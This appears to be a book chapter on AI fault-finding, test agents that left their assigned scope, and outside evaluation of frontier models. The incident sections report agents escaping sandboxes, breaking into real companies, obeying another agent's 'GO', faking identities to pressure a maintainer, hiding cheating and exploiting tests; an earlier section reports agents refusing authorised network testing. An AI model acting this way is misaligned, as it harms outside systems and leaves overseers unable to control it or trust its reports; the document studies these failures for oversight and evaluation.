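The scale of AI fault-finding grew in spring 2026. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are faults unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, claimed more than 10,000 faults of high or critical severity, found with about 50 partner organisations. Outsiders could not check either number, because finders normally keep the details private until there is a patch.

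Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard is more useful because it separates model-generated findings from those people have confirmed. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for Mythos Preview and its other models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
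| Reported without the outside check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That rate may not hold for all the candidates, since the firms have reviewed only a sixth of them and Anthropic gives priority to the most severe. The figure also includes faults that somebody had already reported and faults that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the code. Anthropic engages the firms, which makes this a second-party evaluation, and warns that they may accept false findings or reject real ones.

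Nearly two-thirds of the reports sent to maintainers had not gone through the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but the rest had to check them themselves.

Anthropic calls the number of patches the more reliable measure, though it lags behind. A patch means somebody responsible for the program thought the fault worth fixing. By that measure, Anthropic's models had 629 successes, which is still remarkable for one year but less than 2% of the headline figure. The true number of serious faults is probably much higher than 629, but nobody yet knows how much higher.

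The dashboard also lists a hash of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not rewritten them, though a matching hash does not show that the fault is real.

In June, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, the dashboard had 1,596 reported faults and 97 patches. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched faults had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

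GitHub and Microsoft did more of the sorting themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

### What reaches the maintainers

Many of the people who receive these reports are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how chatbots at first produced politely worded reports of faults that did not exist. One report named a function that curl doesn't contain and included an invented crash record. The project stopped paying bounties early in 2026, partly to remove the incentive to send such reports.

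The reports have since improved, and Stenberg now receives large numbers of mostly accurate ones. They often describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability, because the tools are good at finding bugs but weaker at judging whether an attacker could use them. He says that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that good ones take longer. Once he has confirmed a bug, it is usually quick to fix.

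Other projects have had similar trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the security inbox at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same faults with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). In October, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

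The cost of a search has moved from the person who runs it to the person who reviews the results. Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000. That assumes someone reads every finding, which a sensible team wouldn't do, but people who run scans have little reason to limit what they report when someone else pays for the review.

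GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the attack with each report to its own bounty programme. Google has stopped accepting reports to its open-source bounty programme from 1 October 2026 and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Closing a bounty keeps out good reports as well as bad ones. Shubham Shah, a respected researcher, told Help Net Security that he could not see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that treat him like a stranger with no record.

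Torvalds wants anyone who finds a bug with AI to send a patch too. That would help, but maintainers have good reason to read every such patch closely, because many of the patches that passed the tests in the AI Cyber Challenge were wrong.

Delays in patching matter more than they used to. Maintainers traditionally keep a fault secret until a fix is ready, but open-source development happens in public, and a small code change can reveal the fault. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which makes secrecy less useful and fast patching more important. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview built attacks on recently disclosed faults in Firefox and Windows within hours, for about $2,000 each. A patch also protects only those who install it.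 If the online shop's web server uses a library that its maintainers repaired in October, the shop remains exposed until someone updates the server.

### Refusals and vetted access

Claude Code and MAPTA refused to test the university's network, although the university had authorised the work. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and did not refuse. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold and its prompts. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, a review of 274 papers, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models often refuse a task when asked directly but carry it out inside an agent.

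This kind of refusal separates honest testers from criminals poorly, because it stops a tester who uses an ordinary product but not a criminal with enough programming skill to write another scaffold. A model that accepted every claim of authorisation would be no better, because a thief can claim the owner's permission as easily as a tester can.

Developers have therefore begun to vet customers instead of screening individual requests. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. OpenAI runs similar programmes called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

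The case for vetting is that it gives defenders a head start. They can use the best model to look for faults before attackers have anything as good, and a tester with a signed contract doesn't have to disguise a legitimate job to get it done. But the head start may be short, since downloadable models have been only months behind the best ones. Vetting also favours large organisations, because one with a security department can pass more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small software library, even if thousands of companies depend on that library.

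A head start also helps defenders only if they use it to repair faults. By November, about one in eight of the faults Anthropic reported had been patched, and much of the head start has so far gone into lengthening the list of known weaknesses. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, that AI coding tools add to maintainers' review work while many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep. These problems are a stronger argument for paying maintainers and checking reports before sending them than for opening the models to everyone, since wider access would increase both reports and attacks.

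Vetting the tester does not control what the agent does once it is running. Every agent in the university study stayed within its scope, but a researcher was watching each one and could switch it off.

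## Incident reports: test agents that left their assigned targets

In several 2026 tests, unlike in the university study, nobody was watching closely enough to stop agents that left their assigned targets, and some of these agents broke into systems whose owners had never agreed to a test.

### What makes a break-in lawful

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder means to help. A penetration tester therefore begins by getting written authorisation from someone entitled to give it. The online shop can authorise an attack on its own web server, but not on the separate company that delivers its emails. The agreement sets out the scope, and a careful tester treats anything it doesn't list as forbidden. It also gives emergency contacts on both sides and the conditions for stopping the test, such as a server crashing or turning out to belong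 to someone else.

Most of this is harder to apply when the tester is an autonomous agent. Its only information about the scope is its prompt, which may be vague or wrong, and it has to infer who owns any machine it finds, possibly with nobody to ask. It can try thousands of addresses overnight, so only a person or program monitoring it can stop it in time. A human tester who is unsure about a server has good reason to phone the client, because a wrong guess could lead to prosecution. An agent doesn't face that risk, and its training may have rewarded persistence.

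### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could exploit faults in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, that had no internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability.

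OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out through the package service and searched the internet for answers to their tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

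The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. This gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they had begun leaving one another notes in the package service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read online that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

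Some agents refused to join in, and others hesitated. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A human tester with the same doubt would have phoned the client, but this agent accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to give it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity brought down the package service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.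 According to Fortune (2026), the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, did not cover these earlier decisions because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI believes its usual protections would have helped. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This test favours the monitor because OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with hindsight.

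### Irregular's test environment

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models broke into three organisations while attempting capture-the-flag challenges in an environment run by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope.

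Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually wrote that the system was real but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

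When Anthropic later restarted the research model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, since the prompts had told Claude that nothing was real and Claude seemed to believe it. Anthropic's later assessment is harsher. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that its models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. This suggests that a company's first incident report is more reliable about dates and damage than about the cause.

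The first count was also incomplete because Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Irregular's tests also led to an incident at OpenAI. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 4 August. A misconfiguration had again left the internet connection open. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also links Irregular's misconfigurations to an incident at Meta.

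Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, wrote after Anthropic's July disclosure that reports from two developers in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The other Irregular cases are weaker evidence of a pattern than unrelated cases would be, because they came from one supplier's mistakes. But they show that models from more than one developer will attack a real company when a test is badly set up.

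### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

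| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The agent had written that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

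According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable without leaving the scope. These problems with the prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

The runs were not independent, so the table's failure rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol may not show how often each model would fail on its own. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents used them. In the one run where it failed, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left behind, so it might have behaved differently if AISI had tested it alone.

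AISI's ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, while Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure predicts how often an agent will attack outsiders. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, even if it had no trouble with its task, while AISI's agents faced a very hard task with the connection open. Incident reports can prove that a failure is possible and help explain how it happened, but testers have to run the same situation many times and count the failures to learn how often it happens.

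### Measuring how often agents leave their scope

Before its own incident, AISI had begun counting how often models tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, meaning that they took an out-of-scope or forbidden action to complete a task. On 21 July, it reported that every model it tested had sometimes done so. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards. The definition covers small shortcuts as well as serious attacks, so these figures do not show how often a model would deceive a stranger.

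On 28 September, AISI published a test of supply-chain attacks, run in a simulation that put no real person or company at risk. In these attacks, an intruder reaches victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked the agents to attack this way, and the targets were outside their assignment. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket, describing the external tests in Astra's system card, adds that the model sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval.

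In the same system card, OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary coding work and worse in a hacking exercise.

A model's behaviour in a simulation is also hard to interpret. Anthropic built a challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Attacking a fake company in an exercise hurts nobody, but Mythos 5 had also written that the real internet was simulated. A model that holds back only when it believes its targets are real is therefore safe only if it can tell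 real targets from simulated ones.

### How testing practice changed

Noticing the problem usually took the longest. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's agents first got back onto the internet 11 days before the alert of 19 July. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August at the earliest.

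AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action while a test is running. OpenAI requires a monitor to read the model's reasoning in every evaluation or reinforcement-learning run that gives tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call looked for a reason to stop the run and did not find one, but the new rule would make pausing the default.

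A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning. When Anthropic tested such a monitor on the company's own incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's argument that everything was simulated was so persuasive. Anthropic's monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Testers have also restricted internet access. AISI now requires a justification for turning it on, and kept it off when testing models on Zero Energy. This makes tests less realistic, because an agent that cannot download tools may look weaker than the one a real attacker would use. Partial access can also fail. OpenAI's package service was meant to give agents software without the rest of the internet, but the agents used it to get out of the test environment.

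Writing clearer prompts takes much less work. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's experience gives reason to doubt this, because its prompt did name the systems in scope. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a faulty challenge that can't be solved within scope.

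Several of these cases happened at outside testers. AISI's independence from the developers may have made it easier to publish an embarrassing report, but it did not keep the agents inside the range. Outside testers often receive models with safeguards removed, and the developer and the tester may each assume that the other has checked the containment. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access and stop conditions with outside testers. Irregular plans a white paper on containment, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

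Agents continued to leave their scope after these changes began. ITPro reported that OpenAI decided not to release a new Astra model because the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That figure depends on what California counts as an incident.

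## Do outside evaluations change anything? The arguments and the published record

Outside testing did not prevent the break-ins of July 2026, and some of the agents that broke in were working in environments that outside testers ran. Anthropic and OpenAI still responded to that summer's events by promising outsiders a larger role, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Whether a larger role makes sense depends on what outsiders add to a developer's own tests and whether anyone acts on their findings.

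### Why involve outsiders

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result. Suppose the online shop built its agent itself, and its red team found the delivery-note attack a week before the Christmas rush. The manager who would have to delay the launch may also decide how serious the attack is. Without lying, the team could allow ten tries instead of a hundred, or count a doubtful reply as harmless, and either choice would tend to lower the ASR. According to NTIA's *independent evaluations*, part of a US government report, organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

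Outsiders may also know things that the developer's staff do not. Longpre and colleagues point out that there are far more potential testers outside AI companies than inside them, and that these outsiders cover more kinds of expertise and can respond quickly to a new problem. The test on the university network offers some support for this, since most of the faults appeared in only one or two professionals' reports.

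A developer has good reason not to publish the questions from a test of bioweapons knowledge, but readers then have to take the result on trust. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a list of reporting criteria called STREAM. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. The need for secrecy can justify withholding the questions, but it is a weak reason to omit that statement, because a company could usually say what score would have changed its conclusion without giving useful information to a criminal.

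*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) claims that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. An outsider who has read the confidential evidence could at least tell the public whether that evidence supports the developer's claims.

These arguments call for different kinds of evaluators. A biologist whom the developer hires for a month brings new skills but does little to reduce the conflict of interest. Someone who checks confidential evidence needs access and independence, but may not need to run any tests. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* criticizes the common practice of treating testing and checking evidence as one job. Its author suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts in a risk assessment and that the company should report the rest. That is realistic, given how much more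 the company knows, but it leaves the outsider dependent on the company's choice of facts. OpenAI's outside investigators had this problem after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company asked them to cover only one week.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outsiders: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

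In confirmation, an outside assessor checks the developer's own work. If a model falls just below the company's threshold for dangerous ability, the assessor might rerun the deciding tests. The assessor might also check whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. In robustness work, assessors use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they lend the developer extra staff or specialist knowledge.

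The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal testing but do not replace it, and that few organisations can yet do them well. It leaves developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how much they examine. None of the three functions it lists is to guard against a developer's interest in a good result, although it does want assessors to exercise independent judgment.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mostly about how an outside test can go wrong. It asks evaluators to say whether they are measuring what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. Each needs a different set-up. A tester comparing models should usually give them all the same tools, while a tester measuring the most that one model can do should give it the best tools a capable user would have.

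This is good advice, and OpenAI gives a convincing example. When AISI raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the models. But the playbook covers only measuring and reporting, and sets no deadline or procedure for acting on a bad result.

### Objections, and how well they stand up

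Outside evaluators usually know a model less well than its developers do, and this can make a dangerous model look safe. An evaluator who can't get the model to complete an attack may report that it lacks the ability, when the real problem was a poor scaffold. OpenAI now shares advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks outsiders who measure the models' abilities to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent.

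That helps, but an evaluator who uses only the developer's set-up may repeat the developer's blind spots. In its test of GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute (AISI) combined its own tools with material from OpenAI. Its experts used Codex to build their own attack software and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Not all outside evaluators are short of staff. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's safety evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

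Evaluators can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting the tests. When METR discounted these, the estimate fell to about six hours.

A more worrying objection is that evaluators who need access may soften their findings. NPR reports that METR has disclosed a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies: it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. METR says it takes no other payment from them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)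 likewise describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few companies. Even without a threat, an evaluator deciding whether to write "serious" or "notable" in a report knows that the next model is due in a few months and that the company may not invite them to test it.

Some evaluators have publicly criticised developers. METR disagreed in public with part of Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR publish its Frontier Risk Report without their approval. These cases show that evaluators can criticise a developer and keep working, but not how often evaluators drop a criticism, because deleted criticism doesn't appear in the published report.

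Evaluators can get around the problem by testing models without asking the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers, but says its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen both release models that anyone can download. With a closed model, an uninvited tester can use only the public product, as the US auditors did in their covert tests.

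Stricter rules on personal ties would help less than they seem to, because the field is small. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

Another risk is that readers take a passed test as proof of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. AISI has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to call any system "safe". A busy manager at the shop who is comparing two models may miss that disclaimer and notice only that AISI tested one of them.

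One result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could mislead readers without its disclaimer. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, to see whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a comparison condition. Apollo could report this only because OpenAI had given it the model's reasoning; otherwise, it would have reported only that the model passed.

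Some critics object to outside evaluation altogether, because an evaluator has to find a danger before anyone will consider delaying a model. If the evaluator runs out of time and finds nothing, the release goes ahead. Since tests cannot prove a model safe, these critics say this puts the burden of proof on the public when it should fall on the company creating the risk. They also argue that evaluators make matters worse, because companies and politicians can point to evaluations that can't stop a release, and that the people and money used for testing could have gone into campaigning for a law.

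The usual reply is that where no law requires a developer to prove its model safe, the public already has to make the case for restricting it, so evaluators did not create that burden. Legislators will also find it easier to require testing if competent testers exist. This answers the claim that evaluators shifted the burden, but not the claim that voluntary testing reduces the pressure for compulsory rules. Nobody seems to have good evidence either way on the second claim. Both sides should still agree that testing is worth much less if nobody acts on the results.

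Two practical objections are weaker. NTIA warned that pressure to admit outsiders may discourage honest self-examination, presumably because staff write less freely when they expect outsiders to read their notes. A developer could partly avoid this by sharing the test results but not every internal discussion. In NTIA's *required evaluations*, industry groups call compulsory outside audits premature, and the US Chamber of Commerce says an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That might deter a small company, but it is a tiny fraction of the budget for training a leading model.

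### How much time and access outsiders get

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

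Some tests can't go much faster, even if the tester works harder. A GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, for instance, typically took nearly two days. SecureBio's four business days covered six calendar days. In that time, an evaluator could do many runs at once, but only about three if each depended on the result of the last.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has compared the access that developers give outside testers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses published documents and companies' survey answers, collected up to 3 June 2026. Four of the nine companies named outside testers for the model the index examined.

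| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Most open version tested | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Not stated | Pre-release versions, with their reasoning | Tester may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Five organisations, including AISI and Apollo | 2–3 weeks | No refusal training or filters | Pre-release results need approval |
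| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | 2–3 weeks | Filters off | Google writes a summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo and Irregular | Not stated | No refusal training or filters | Not stated |

Of the other companies, Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The institute found no public mention of such tests by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI did not specify any in the report on its model.

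The version of a model that a tester receives matters as much as the time allowed for testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) found that outsiders mostly tested models with their safeguards already on. If such a model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. OpenAI and Meta have since told the institute that they gave some testers versions without refusal training or filters, which is an improvement.

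Other changes are harder to interpret because the Future of Life Institute's two editions cover different models and rely partly on what companies say about themselves. In the previous edition, the longest access Google gave outside testers was between three and five weeks, and Meta had reported no outside testing of Llama 4. It seems that Google's testers have since lost time and Meta's have gained access.

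Outside evaluations also tend to come late. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after the model was in broad use inside the company. Tests that finish this late can still inform the public release, but they cannot protect the company from what the model does internally. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use.

The institute found no independent review of the developer's own tests for dangerous abilities for any of the nine companies. The Frontier Model Forum calls such a review confirmation and lists it first among its three uses for outsiders. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is similar, but it concerned an earlier model and a different kind of risk. Outsiders therefore seem to test models more than they check developers' evidence, although the argument about confidential evidence is an argument for checking it.

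Secrecy about results affects people well beyond the developer and its testers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how buyers, investors, regulators and journalists react to published scores, and how their reactions influence what developers build. In the paper's simulation of six imaginary developers, keeping part of a benchmark private usually made scores match users' satisfaction more closely, but on a few benchmarks it made the match worse. The paper presents such results as hypotheses, so they are not evidence of how real companies behave. The simulation does illustrate how little information a regulator has, since it can see only what is public.

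### What companies did with the findings

The most direct evidence on whether anyone acts on outside evaluations comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and split them into separate findings.

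| Category | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse | 211 |
| Met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| No specific, proportionate and documented company response | 154 (86%) |

An adverse finding had to be empirical and concern an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe a possible hazard under AI developers' own published safety frameworks. This last requirement is sensible because a company can't easily dismiss such a hazard as something only its critics worry about.

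A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The remedy also had to be proportionate to the risk.

Suppose an outside tester publishes the delivery-note attack, and the shop then limits the agent's database account to the current customer's orders. This counts as a response only if the shop announces the limit and says that the tester's finding led to it. Making the change quietly, or announcing it without mentioning the tester, does not count, although customers are equally well protected in all three cases. A reply that only says the shop takes security seriously does not count either.

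So the 86% figure does not mean that companies ignored 86% of the findings. Let $q$ be the share of findings on which companies acted, and $d$ the share of those actions that they documented and credited. The share of findings with a recorded response is then

$$r = q \times d$$

Here $r$ is 25/179, or 14%. Companies acted on 14% of the findings if they documented every action, 56% if they documented one action in four, and nearly all if they documented one in seven. The study measures $r$, which isn't enough to determine $q$ and $d$ separately.

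Companies have several reasons to act on a finding without saying so. Describing a new filter may help people evade it, and crediting a critic may look like an admission in a lawsuit. The company may already have known about the problem. If an evaluator reports a flaw privately before release, the company may fix it before the evaluator publishes anything, and the finding might then never appear in a study of public reports. Some government testers keep their full findings private, so the study can't include companies' responses to them.

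The record may understate how often companies responded, partly because they had at most a few months to respond to findings from summer 2026. If ten reports describe the same jailbreak and the company credits one of them, the other nine may also look unanswered, even though a single fix dealt with them all. But a company can announce a remedy that doesn't work, so some of the 25 recorded responses may not have fixed the problem. The count also depended on judging which remedies were "proportionate", and another reader might have judged differently.

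Casper and his co-authors claim only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify. Their data support this claim, which is still damaging. If the public can't tell whether a developer has fixed a problem, the developer gets no more credit for fixing it than for ignoring it.

By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched about 12% of the faults that Anthropic had reported to them, close to the Belfer study's 14%. Anyone can confirm that a fault remains unpatched by reading the program's code, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can inspect those companies' closed models in that way.

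Governments did little more with the findings, as far as the record shows. The study documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. A missing record is probably better evidence of inaction for governments than for companies, because a law or an order normally has to be public, whereas a company can change a filter without telling anyone. The study would still miss any use officials made of a finding in private conversations with a developer. It also can't show that the 40 findings caused the policies that took them up, since a government may cite a report to support something it had already decided to do.

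### Following a finding to a fix

Some outside findings have clearly led to changes. Researchers who extracted training data from one of OpenAI's models got OpenAI to patch the weakness, but they did not get Google to do so.

After Irregular reported that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers. The report changed how the company tests models, at least on paper, but not the model itself. It is an awkward success for outside evaluation because Irregular's own test environment was partly at fault.

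Most cases are less clear. GPT-5.6 is far better than GPT-5.1 at resisting text that imitates the model's own reasoning, a trick contestants used in the public contest of spring 2025. OpenAI helped sponsor the contest and may have learned the trick there, but it also trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, which could have found the trick independently. The improvement is public, but it is hard to attribute to the contestants.

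A tester can check whether a weakness has been fixed without knowing who deserves the credit. Rerunning each old attack on every new version, with the same limit on attempts and the same judge, would show which findings developers had addressed. It would also reveal announced fixes that did not work. The tester would have to add some new variations, in case the developer had trained the model on the published attacks.

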